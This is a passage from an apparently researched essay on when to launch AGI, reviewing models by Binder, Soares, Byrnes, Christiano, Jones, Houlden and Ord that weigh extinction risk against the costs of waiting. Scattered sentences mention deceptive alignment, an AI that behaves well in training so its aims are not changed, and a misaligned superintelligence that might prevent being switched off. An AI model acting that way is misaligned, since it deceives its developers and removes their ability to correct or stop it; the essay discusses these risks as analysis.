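If the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 2% of itself each year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the first year of waiting is worthwhile. It lowers the launch risk by about 0.4 percentage points, while the background hazard reduces the chance of success by only about 0.08 points. Waiting remains worthwhile until the launch risk reaches 0.001/0.021, or 4.8%, which takes about 72 years. Humanity's overall chance of success is 89% if it waits that long, compared with 80% if it launches at once.

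Hardly any of today's adults would live to see that launch. For someone who mainly wants to reach it alive, the relevant hazard is their own death rate. If that rate is 2.5% a year, the target becomes 0.025/0.045, or 56%. Today's 20% is well below the target, so they should want to launch immediately.

The table shows how much the results depend on *h* when the risk starts at 20% and *g* is 2%. The first row uses an upper estimate of natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

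| Yearly hazard while waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural extinction risks only) | 0.006% | About 400 years |
| 0.1% (a common benchmark for extinction) | 4.8% | About 72 years |
| 0.22% (extinction risk of 20% a century) | 10% | About 35 years |
| 0.8% (today's world death rate) | 29% | None |
| 2.5% (a person with 40 years left on average) | 56% | None |

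Faster progress on safety can reverse the results in the last two rows. With a death rate of 2.5%, the gain and loss from waiting cancel out when *g* is 10% a year, which would take about two points off a 20% risk in the first year. Waiting is better if *g* is higher.

Binder's own example uses a *g* of 10% and a background hazard of 0.1%. The highest acceptable risk is then about 1%, and a risk that began at 20% would take 30 years to fall that far. When safety improves quickly, people should therefore wait until launch is much safer, but the wait is still shorter than in the slower example. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

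He was more worried about actors who care mainly about their own survival or that of their ideals. A government that fears a nuclear attack faces more danger while it waits than humanity as a whole does, because a war could destroy it without killing everyone. If it puts its own yearly hazard at 1%, and *g* is again 10%, it should be willing to deploy AI at a risk of 9%, whereas the best limit for humanity is 1%.

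Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could sometimes make the world less safe. Suppose a technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%. A government that would have waited at 12% now launches, even though humanity would do better to wait much longer. In the model itself, the technique still helps, because the government would otherwise have launched about three years later, when the risk had drifted down to 9%. The technique does harm only if something useful would have happened in those three years, such as a treaty or someone more careful taking charge. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as technical matters.

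### What happens when the risk cannot fall

If safety makes no progress, *g* is zero and the target becomes *h*/*h*, or 100%. Under Binder's rule, the world should then launch at once whatever the risk. Even with a 99% chance of extinction, launching today gives a 1% chance of success, and each year of waiting slightly reduces that chance.

This is a strange recommendation, because a civilisation with a background hazard of 0.1% a year could otherwise expect to last another thousand years. The model gives those years no weight because Binder assumes the good outcome is so valuable that he can ignore everything before it.

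The assumption is fairly harmless for someone who counts a vast future population. Suppose every year of civilisation is equally valuable and a successful launch would bring a million such years. Giving up a thousand years to attempt the launch then makes sense at any fixed risk of failure below 99.9%.

The assumption can change the answer for people alive today. In the earlier example, where a successful launch turns 40 remaining years into 80, people should refuse any fixed risk above 50%. The 56% target is too high for them because it gives no value to the 40 years they already have. If a successful launch would give them many centuries of life, they could reasonably accept far more risk. The model for existing people in Bostrom (2026) includes the years before and after launch.

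## 2022–2023: whether faster AI research uses up time that safety needs

In Binder's model, the risk of launching AGI falls by the same percentage every year, regardless of how fast AI is advancing or how far away AGI is. Alignment researchers disagreed about both assumptions in 2022 and 2023, when language models were improving quickly. Some believed that alignment needs many years of work that no amount of money or staff can shorten, so faster AI research leaves less time for it. Others believed that a year of safety work achieves little until AGI is near, because researchers can learn most of what they need to know only from systems that resemble AGI. The debate took place mainly on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

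### Serial and parallel work

Many people can do parallel work at the same time, such as running thousands of tests on an AI system. Serial work consists of steps that depend on earlier steps, so extra people hardly speed it up. Nate Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, used a toy model to explain why the difference matters. Soares, who led MIRI at the time, supposed that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

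- 900 person-years are parallel. They come in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, he says, 1,800 people would need ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
- 100 person-years are serial. They form four pieces, and each piece takes 25 years however many people work on it.

The four serial pieces can run side by side, so the whole project takes at least 25 years. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and some AI research would complete all 900 person-years of parallel work but bring AGI two years closer. The serial work would then have only 24 of the 25 years it needs, and alignment would fail.

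Soares expected theoretical work to be the most serial. He thought discoveries like general relativity require someone to spend years rethinking basic concepts, and that a science sometimes has to wait for a new generation to replace a bad set of ideas. If alignment needs three such changes, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it. Experiments on how existing systems behave are easier to divide among researchers.

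Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013; FAI means "friendly AI"). According to *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, he reasoned that safety research depends more than other AI research on insights that build on one another, so a faster economy helps it less. The danger is the same in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, where technology speeds up and safety doesn't. An answer under *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cites an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the premise.

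The toy model makes losing time look more harmful than it usually is. Losing two years makes the project fail only because the work takes 25 years and AGI arrives in 24 years instead of 26. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were ten years away, the project would fail anyway. Nobody knows how long the serial work takes, so the value of an extra year depends on how likely it is to allow the work to finish in time. If the work is equally likely to take any time up to 50 years, and AGI is due within that period, an extra year adds two percentage points to the chance of success. That is more than the 0.8 points needed to make a year's delay worthwhile for people alive today. If the work could take anything up to 200 years, an extra year adds only half a point, which is less than they would need.

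### Trading speed for safety

Soares was responding to researchers who made AI more powerful and defended this by saying they advanced alignment even more. They were appealing to differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. Soares did not object to the principle, but he thought these researchers were applying it badly. He argued that two units of alignment progress for one unit of AI progress can still be a bad trade, because the alignment progress is usually parallel work, while the AI progress uses up serial time.

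One commenter asked whether building AGI also has serial and parallel parts. If it does, a safety researcher who speeds up only the parallel part hardly brings AGI closer. This is less reassuring if AGI mostly needs larger versions of existing systems, because little serial work may then be left to delay it.

Another commenter pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide among many people than mathematics, as the rapid progress of wartime technology suggests. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because researchers have to work out what a solution would look like before large numbers of engineers can help.

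Someone else in the discussion proposed that a complete theory might not be needed. A rough method for aligning today's systems might be enough if those systems could help align slightly more powerful ones, and so on. This works only if the methods stay ahead of the systems, and developers might have to agree not to build anything they can't yet align. If it does work, there may be no piece of safety research that takes 25 years.

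AI systems that do research could also shorten the serial part. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that automation could do more than add researchers, since each system might improve its own research ability much faster than a person can. Work that would take 25 years of human thought might then take far less time. Soares's model leaves out this possibility, which matters more the sooner AI systems can do such research safely.

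### The endgame

The case for late safety work is that, close to AGI, researchers will know what kind of system they have to make safe, they can test their ideas on something similar, and the danger will attract more people and money. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls such work "endgame safety" in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023). He agrees that some of it is essential because, for instance, nobody can check AGI's source code for bugs before the code exists. But he rejects two conclusions that people draw from this.

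One is that AGI should come sooner so that the late work can begin. Byrnes replies in steps:

1. The endgame will come sooner or later.
2. Researchers can do the late work when it comes.
3. Bringing it forward by ten years takes away ten years of earlier work and adds nothing afterwards.
4. The effect is the same as putting every safety researcher into hibernation for ten years and then waking them up.

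This argument is good if the endgame would be equally long and manageable whenever it began. A commenter objected that hardly anyone believed the version Byrnes was attacking. Byrnes then said more about a better version, which claims that the endgame is more likely to go well if it starts soon.

The usual reason for that claim is the risk of an overhang, a stock of unused resources, such as cheap chips, that could make AI improve very suddenly once developers learned to use it. Starting while chips are scarcer might make the last stage slower, leaving more time for safety work. Byrnes thinks this argument depends too much on guessing which obstacles will remain until the end. He also believed in 2023 that the world already had far more computing power than AGI would need once someone knew how to build it. If he was right, hurrying could no longer prevent that overhang.

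He also rejects the conclusion that researchers should leave most safety work until later. He expects them to be short of time at the end, because a less careful developer may be about to launch. They won't be able to hire ten times as many good people overnight, or get through theoretical work ten times faster if they do. New tools take time to build, and people take years to accept unfamiliar ideas. Early findings can also steer AI development towards safer designs, which may never catch up if they are discovered at the last moment. Developers may also see a fault without knowing how to fix it. If a nearly finished AGI deceives them, they may only train it to hide the deception better, or find that they have to start again without enough time to do so.

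OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI. Byrnes expected delay to become harder at that stage, because more powerful actors would think they could win a race. The years just before AGI are valuable only if developers use them for safety.

A commenter under Byrnes's post gave a different reason for wanting the endgame early. At the time, the three companies with the most powerful models were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. If AI systems had begun doing most research then, and Anthropic had used its systems for safety, perhaps a third of automated research would have gone into safety. If five less careful companies caught up over the next two years, the share would fall to about an eighth. The commenter admitted that this argument requires early systems to be both safe and good at alignment research. If they are,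 waiting could make things worse even if safety research was making progress. Bostrom similarly assumes in his 2026 model that safety would improve rapidly once AGI exists, but he uses this to argue for a short pause at that point.

Late work still can't replace all early work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time. Such work is worth starting now even if it helps only when AGI is far away.

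### A year now for half a year later

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI company Conjecture, criticised researchers who sped up AI for the sake of safety. In a comment on the post, Christiano supposed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring AGI only half a year closer, because investment, chip production and training new staff all take time. The world would lose a year now but get half a year back later, so the two effects would cancel out if later years were twice as useful for safety.

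In symbols, let *v* be the safety value of a year now, *w* the value of a year close to AGI, and *r* the share of the lost year that comes back. Speeding up makes AGI safer if

*r* × *w* > *v*.

If *r* is one half, speeding up is worthwhile only if late years are more than twice as valuable as early ones. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe. By that estimate, speeding up would be worthwhile even if only a little over a tenth of the lost year were regained.

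But he thought faster progress had helped only until around the time of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thought it had probably been harmful since then, because each year had already become much more valuable. He also said he might well come to think this judgement was wrong. Conjecture put the change slightly earlier, around GPT-2.

There is little evidence about *r*. A member of AI Impacts, a research group, told Christiano in a reply that the group's early data on AI and other technologies suggested a large advance has no effect on the rate of later progress. If so, *r* is close to zero and nothing makes up for the lost year. But the data were unpublished and incomplete, and nobody had analysed them rigorously.

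Conjecture objected to reducing overhangs at all. Using up an overhang requires discovering what existing systems can do, which itself makes AI more powerful. For example, developers found that language models reason better when they write out intermediate steps, and then trained models to do this. Conjecture believed that AI had advanced more slowly while few people knew the technique. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines, because researchers working on mathematical problems would have tried the technique anyway.

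*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns that a small push today can compound into a large one later. Commenters answered that under steady exponential growth, the gap in ability keeps widening but the amount of time lost stays the same. If AI's abilities double every year, a sudden 10% improvement brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks. The time lost could still grow if an early success attracted extra investment, as Conjecture feared.

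### A lower estimate of the danger

*A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* (2023), a LessWrong post, supports faster AI without relying on these claims about late work. ("Capabilities work" means research that makes AI more powerful.) Its main premise concerns deceptive alignment, in which an AI system has aims of its own but behaves well in training so that its developers won't change them. This failure is especially worrying because ordinary testing might not detect it. The post's author had once put its probability at 30–60%, but changed position after reading arguments that it was very unlikely.

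The other premise is that powerful AI systems tend to form the same concepts as people, which would make it easier to give them the right goals. The author concluded that alignment had a 50–70% chance of working by default, and that the total risk was only 0.1–10%. A later edit called the 50–70% estimate overconfident.

This is close to the opposite of saying the risk is intractable. The author believed that developers could solve most of the remaining problems by trial and error once deceptive alignment was no longer a concern, and someone who thinks nothing can reduce the risk can't rely on that optimism.

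The second premise is weak. Two chess players can understand the board in the same terms and still try to beat each other, so shared concepts don't guarantee shared goals. The person whose arguments had changed the author's mind still thought effort was better spent making AI safer than making it more powerful, partly because AI could go wrong in other ways.

Commenters also disputed that low risk would justify speeding up AI. The author had compared AGI to a bet with a 70% chance of gaining 1,000 units of wellbeing and a 30% chance of losing 1,000, for an average gain of 400. That is a reason to prefer the bet to no AGI at all, but people who wait can still take it later. If waiting raised the chance of winning to 71%, the average gain would rise to 420, so waiting would be better if the delay itself lost less than 20 units.

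One commenter made Bostrom's point that, because of future generations, lowering the risk by one percentage point would easily justify a 20-year delay. Another replied that 32% of the people now alive would die during the delay, so the risk would have to fall by more than 32 points to justify it. That figure looks too high, since 62 million deaths a year for 20 years is about 15.5% of the world's population. But even a 15.5-point threshold is far above the one-point reduction in the example, so people who care only about those now alive should still refuse the delay.

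### The costs of caution

Calls for a moratorium on AI development grew louder in 2023. Josh Cason objected on Twitter that people with terminal illnesses might die before it ended. Some people who favoured slowing down took this objection seriously and described the harm that caution would cause.

Nearly everyone who dies each day might live longer with advanced enough medicine. Five million children die each year before they turn five. Tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers work on such problems, but AI that could do their jobs might do the work of hundreds of millions of them. If people would otherwise cure cancer in 2200, such AI might let them do it within a few years of its arrival.

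The argument assumes that AI would speed up medicine enormously and that delaying AI would delay the cures by about the same amount of time. Critics questioned the first assumption by pointing to the covid vaccines. Scientists designed them very quickly, but trials, manufacturing and distribution took much longer, and more researchers wouldn't have removed all of those obstacles. Supporters replied that even a cure that took several years to reach patients would arrive more than a century early. AI might also help run the factories and find more reliable ways to test drugs.

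The second premise fails if specialised medical AI can make the same discoveries without the dangers of AGI. Society could then hold back general systems and let medical research continue. But a system isn't safe just because it is specialised, since an AI as good at designing viruses as GPT-4 was at writing would be dangerous.

Another objection concerned consent. Someone who is dying may reasonably accept a 10% risk of death for a chance of a cure, but launching AGI imposes the risk on everyone else too. One person who argued that delaying AI would lead to deaths thought faster AI might be the best chance for grandparents in their nineties, but still wanted to slow down because humanity couldn't recover from a catastrophe. These views are consistent, because the deaths are a reason not to waste time but don't determine whether waiting would make AGI safer.

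### What the timing estimates looked like in 2022

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tried to compare all the risks on one scale. He cited forecasts that gave a 50% chance of AGI or transformative AI by about 2040, and he judged that systems such as GPT-3 were not yet capable of endangering humanity. He guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point, so alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

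One point a year was a rough judgement. McAleese expected progress to slow as researchers solved the easier problems, but he also expected more people to join the field and their work to become more relevant as AGI approached. He assumed these effects together would make progress roughly linear.

He then compared the gain with the background risk of waiting. Using Ord's estimates, he put the total risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. A year of research would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting would add. He thought humanity could wait a thousand years if there were no other dangers.

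Other dangerous technologies strengthen the case for building AI sooner. McAleese put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other future inventions at about 8% this century, similar to Ord's 10% for AI. A well-aligned superintelligence might protect people from these inventions if it came first. But rushing to build it first would leave less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese preferred differential technological development, which would make waiting safer by slowing the other dangerous technologies too. Even without it, 8% a century averages about 0.08 percentage points a year, well below the one-point reduction he expected from alignment research. That average could mislead, though, if most of the danger came in a few years.

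McAleese estimated that alignment research lowers the risk by one point a year. He thought this only had to be right to within a factor of ten, because the risks he was comparing differ by much more than that. That isn't precise enough for people alive today, because one point is only slightly above their threshold of about 0.8 points a year. If alignment research lowered the risk by half a point a year instead, they would do better with an earlier launch.

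## 2023–2025: Jones's economic models of growth against extinction risk

Break-even figures like these count deaths but leave out the extra income that AGI might bring. Charles Jones of Stanford weighed that income against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper he later published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His models estimate how low a fixed risk of extinction must be for much faster growth to justify launching AGI.

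### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* for as long as it runs, and each year of running it carries a chance δ (delta) of extinction. A planner for the whole society chooses *T*, the number of years. To keep the mathematics short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at the start, so either everyone dies at once or everyone survives and consumes the higher amount forever. Expected welfare is

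e^(−δ*T*) × (*N*/ρ) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

The first factor is the chance of survival. *N* is the population, ρ (rho) is the discount rate, *c*₀ is consumption today, and *u* is how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption, with death counting as zero.

Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile while the extra growth is worth more than the lives it endangers. *N* and ρ affect both sides equally and cancel out, so the planner should stop when

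*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans' lives are usually valued at about $250,000 a year, and their consumption is around $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate. If δ is 1%, *g*/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. If δ is 2%, *g*/δ is 5. That is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

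The time *v* takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the measure of diminishing utility from Aschenbrenner's model. The table gives his results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

### Why diminishing utility matters so much

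With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life. If *c* is consumption relative to today's level, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*. Raising this value from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to get it.

If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*. That is 6 today and can never reach 7, so even unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better, and nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to get it. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide most of the same improvement. Jones's second model takes this into account and finds that people should accept a risk of only about 7% for a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), they should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones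 finds this unappealing and prefers values of γ above 1.

harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value of γ at around 1.5. By Jones's formula, that would mean running the AI for about eight years at a total risk of 8%, much closer to the cautious results than to the logarithmic one.

The ceiling of 7 is open to question. In a summary and extension of the paper, also called *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) relays Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person today can probably live better than one could a thousand years ago, because there are new medicines, foods and electronics to buy. If AI invented equally important things, the ceiling would rise and growth would justify more risk than Jones calculates. His figure of 6 comes from choices that Americans make at today's incomes, which is weak evidence about life with fifty times the income.

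By Jones's formula, poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, the average American should refuse to run the AI at all, while someone who consumes half as much should want to run it for over five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Jones also worries that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford. These groups can't each choose their own level of risk, because extinction would kill them all.

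### When AI also saves lives

The second model adds medicine. Society now decides once, between launching AI and never launching it, and δ becomes a single chance of extinction at launch. Society should launch if

(1 − δ) × *U*(AI) > *U*(no AI),

where *U* is the total discounted welfare of present and future people. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *U*(no AI)/*U*(AI).

For γ = 2, *U* per person alive today comes to

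7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*),

where *r* is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets the first two terms to 1% together and the death rate to 1%, which means people live for 100 years on average. Without AI, *r* is 2% and growth is 2%, so *U* is 325. If AI raises growth to 10% and does nothing for health, *U* is about 342, and the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, *r* falls to 1.5% and *U* rises to 458, so the highest acceptable risk is 29%.

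| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the two lower rows, halving the death rate matters far more than going from 10% growth to infinite consumption. Extra income within a year goes to things people want less and less, while an extra year of life lets them enjoy the first and most valuable part of another year's income. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units", since a person loses the same thing by dying of cancer as by dying in an AI catastrophe. In his model, later years count for less only because of discounting, whereas Bostrom's 2026 calculation also considers the possibility that extra years lose value in themselves.

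Discounting explains why the cutoffs are close to 25%. As Houlden points out, someone who discounts their own future at 1% a year and has a 1% chance of dying each year can expect the equivalent of 1/0.02, or 50, undiscounted years. Halving the chance of dying each year raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25% chance of dying at launch brings it back to 50. With no discounting, a doubled lifespan would be worth a 50% risk.

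Jones then discounted the distant future less. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, and γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. This cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero, which is consistent with Bostrom's 2003 essay. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future will accept almost any extinction risk for that growth. But the 91% cutoff applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Nearly all those future people could still have longer lives if the launch came a century later, so the figure doesn't support hurrying.

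The result also depends on the assumption that doubling the population doubles its value. harsimony tested other ways of valuing population, supposing that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Under Jones's assumption, the highest acceptable risk is then 52%. If each addition to the population matters less than the one before, it can be as low as 8%. Valuing the logarithm of population gives 36%, but that calculation sets the starting population to 1. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, the people already alive add nothing to the total, so the calculation understates the loss if they die.

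Jones acknowledges another assumption that many people would reject, which is that his planner regards the certain death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. In the second model, births are proportional to population, so losing a tenth of the people also means losing a tenth of all future people. Real populations can recover from disasters but not from extinction, which is a good reason to set a stricter limit than his.

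### When waiting can make AI safer

The risk in Jones's models doesn't fall with time. He says in his conclusion that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once the risk can't fall any further. His cutoffs are therefore most useful to someone who accepts premise 1. If γ is 2, such a person should want to launch AGI immediately at any risk below 29% if it would halve the death rate. If it would only make people richer, the cutoff drops to about 5%, so the argument for speed depends mostly on medical advances.

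A small change to the second model shows how much safety progress would justify waiting. With γ = 2, welfare is 458 after a successful launch that halves the death rate. If the launch risk is 10%, a year's delay lowers welfare by about 2.1 units, because people spend another year without the benefits. Each percentage point cut from the risk adds 1% of 458, or about 4.6 units. Delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.46 percentage points a year. The threshold in the simple count of lives was higher, at 0.8 points, partly because that count assumed AGI would have saved everyone who died while waiting.

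Houlden extended Jones's first model to include growth without AI and pauses for safety work. Jones had assumed that growth stops when the AI is switched off. Houlden let consumption keep growing at 2% a year, so switching the AI off gives up less growth. With utility close to logarithmic, 10% growth from AI and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, it was no longer worth running the AI at all.

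Houlden next considered a six-month pause before running an AI that would raise growth to 30% a year at a yearly risk of 1%. The pause lowered that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. Its effect on total discounted welfare ranged from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause increased welfare only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk.

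The planner could also choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling at a rate of 10% or 20% per year of waiting. Houlden's original table included pauses of five and thirteen years, which lowered the risk from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27%. The table showed no pause when extra consumption lost its value quickly, so delay looked pointless at the values of γ that Jones favours.

That result was partly a mistake. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had searched only nearby options and missed better ones further away. With new code, some pause was worthwhile in cases where the table had shown none. With a 4% discount rate and a risk that falls at 10% a year, the model's best pause is about five years if γ is 2 and about four years if γ is 3.

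However, a five-year pause raises total welfare by only about 0.2% in the first case, and by less in the second. Without a pause, a planner with γ = 2 would run the AI for less than three and a half years, at a total risk of about 3%, so safety work could remove little risk. This result also assumes that the planner can switch the AI off again. A misaligned superintelligence might prevent that, and the second model, which has a single risk at launch, fits such a case better.

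Houlden cautions against taking any of the numbers literally. The extension assumes that risk falls during a pause, which Houlden says is unlikely without investment in safety. It also leaves out what people might learn while waiting about how dangerous AI is, which could be valuable because extinction is irreversible.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes it for granted that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. A single extinction risk arrives at the end of *T* years. If people spend *x* on safety in the meantime, the risk is

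δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ (phi) is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α (alpha) is how quickly spending removes that share. Since α is hard to picture, Jones replaces it with ξ (xi), the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. If either φ or ξ is zero, spending cannot reduce the risk, which is the strongest version of the effort claim.

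Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk in ten years' time, half of which safety spending can remove, and sets ξ to one half as well. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would eliminate two thirds of the removable risk and leave a total risk of 0.67%.

The recommendation is so large because Americans place a high value on their lives. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person, which is around $85,000. Jones also compares AI with covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of GDP, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

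| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending works less well (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Spending works better (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| A future generation as large as today's population also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

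People should spend less than in the baseline when spending works badly, because each dollar buys too little safety. They should also spend less when it works very well, because they need fewer dollars to remove most of the danger.

If spending works badly enough, they should spend nothing. By Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × *T* × WTP < 1,

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is what people would give to remove all the removable risk. In the baseline it is 60% of a year's GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If ξ were five times smaller, the left side would be 0.6, and the first dollar spent on safety would already cost people more than it was worth to them. Solving the model exactly puts the limit at a ξ of about 0.15. Spending on safety can therefore be a waste even if it reduces the risk a little.

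The limit is much lower if AI is more dangerous. With a 10% risk, half of it removable, some spending is worthwhile unless ξ is below about 0.016. Anyone who puts the risk that high and still thinks people should spend nothing must believe that spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than 2% of the removable risk. That is a much stronger claim than that alignment is hard or that today's research is going badly.

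Nobody has measured ξ or φ. Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, letting δ₀ vary from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, and ξ from 0 to 0.99. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about a third. These results depend on the ranges he chose, in which a year's GDP removes about half of the removable risk on average. Someone who thinks ξ is probably close to zero would find that the best level is zero much more often.

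Jones still thinks the practical conclusion holds. In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), he says spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify. He also notes that AI companies don't bear the full consequences of the risks they impose on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. His business school, Stanford GSB (2026), quotes him as saying the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

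Someone who accepts Jones's baseline could support an enormous safety budget and still want AGI soon, because an initial risk of only 1% leaves little danger for a long delay to remove. In Jones's table, having 20 years to prepare instead of five lowers the remaining risk from 0.78% to 0.62%. That is about 0.01 percentage points for each extra year, far below the 0.8 points a year that would make waiting worthwhile for people alive today.

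## 2024: whether faster progress also brings humanity's end nearer

Jones's planner discounts later years, so the date on which humanity ends hardly affects the results. That date can matter a great deal to someone who counts every year equally, because faster progress might bring it closer. Toby Ord gives the mathematics behind this point in a book chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, and discusses the consequences in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought. Both are about progress in general, but the same reasoning applies to the date of AGI.

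### The future as an area under a curve

Ord graphs the value of humanity at each moment against time. On a simple utilitarian view, the height of the curve is the total happiness in the world at that time minus the total suffering. The area under the curve from now until humanity ends is the value of the whole future. If every kind of progress came a year sooner, the curve would move one year to the left.

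To see whether that would be an improvement, divide the area into slices. Slice *A* is the coming year, and slice *B* is everything from then until humanity's expected end. Slice *C* is the year that would have come next if humanity had lasted a little longer. Without any change, the future is worth *A* + *B*. If progress moves ahead by a year, people skip *A*, and whether they get anything in return depends on what brings humanity to an end:

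- An exogenous end comes on a fixed calendar date, however fast people progress. The future is then worth *B* + *C*.
- An endogenous end depends on progress, so it also comes a year sooner. The future is then worth only *B*.

Let *v*₀ be the value of a year now and *v*ₜ the value of the final year. If the date of humanity's end doesn't depend on progress (an exogenous end), advancing progress by a year changes the value of the future by about *v*ₜ − *v*₀. If the advance also brings the end a year closer (an endogenous end), the change is −*v*₀. If the final year would be ten times as good as the present one, the advance gains the equivalent of nine present years in the first case and loses one in the second. Ord compares the loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

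The sun burning out and an asteroid impact are exogenous ends. Nuclear war, running out of resources too early and a slow decline into bureaucracy are endogenous ones. Ord doesn't say which kind is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He objects that historians can document how much progress has improved people's lives without learning whether it also shortens humanity's future.

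As in Bostrom's 2003 argument, these gains and losses are small compared with the value of reducing existential risk. Ord estimates that if humanity would otherwise last a million years, a one-year advance is worth only about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. But if nothing can reduce the risk, the choice of date depends on smaller effects like the one Ord describes.

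### A launch whose risk never falls

Ord doesn't model the launch of AGI, but a simple example can apply his distinction to it. Suppose a year is worth *q*₀ before launch and *q*₁ after a successful one. The launch happens in *T* years and has a fixed chance *p* of killing everyone. An unsuccessful launch ends humanity's future immediately, so the remaining uncertainty is when that future would end after a successful launch.

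If it would end on a fixed date, *D* years from now, the expected value of the future is

*q*₀ × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *q*₁ × (*D* − *T*).

Each year of delay adds a year worth *q*₀ and removes one with an expected value of (1 − *p*) × *q*₁. An earlier launch is therefore better if

(1 − *p*) × *q*₁ > *q*₀.

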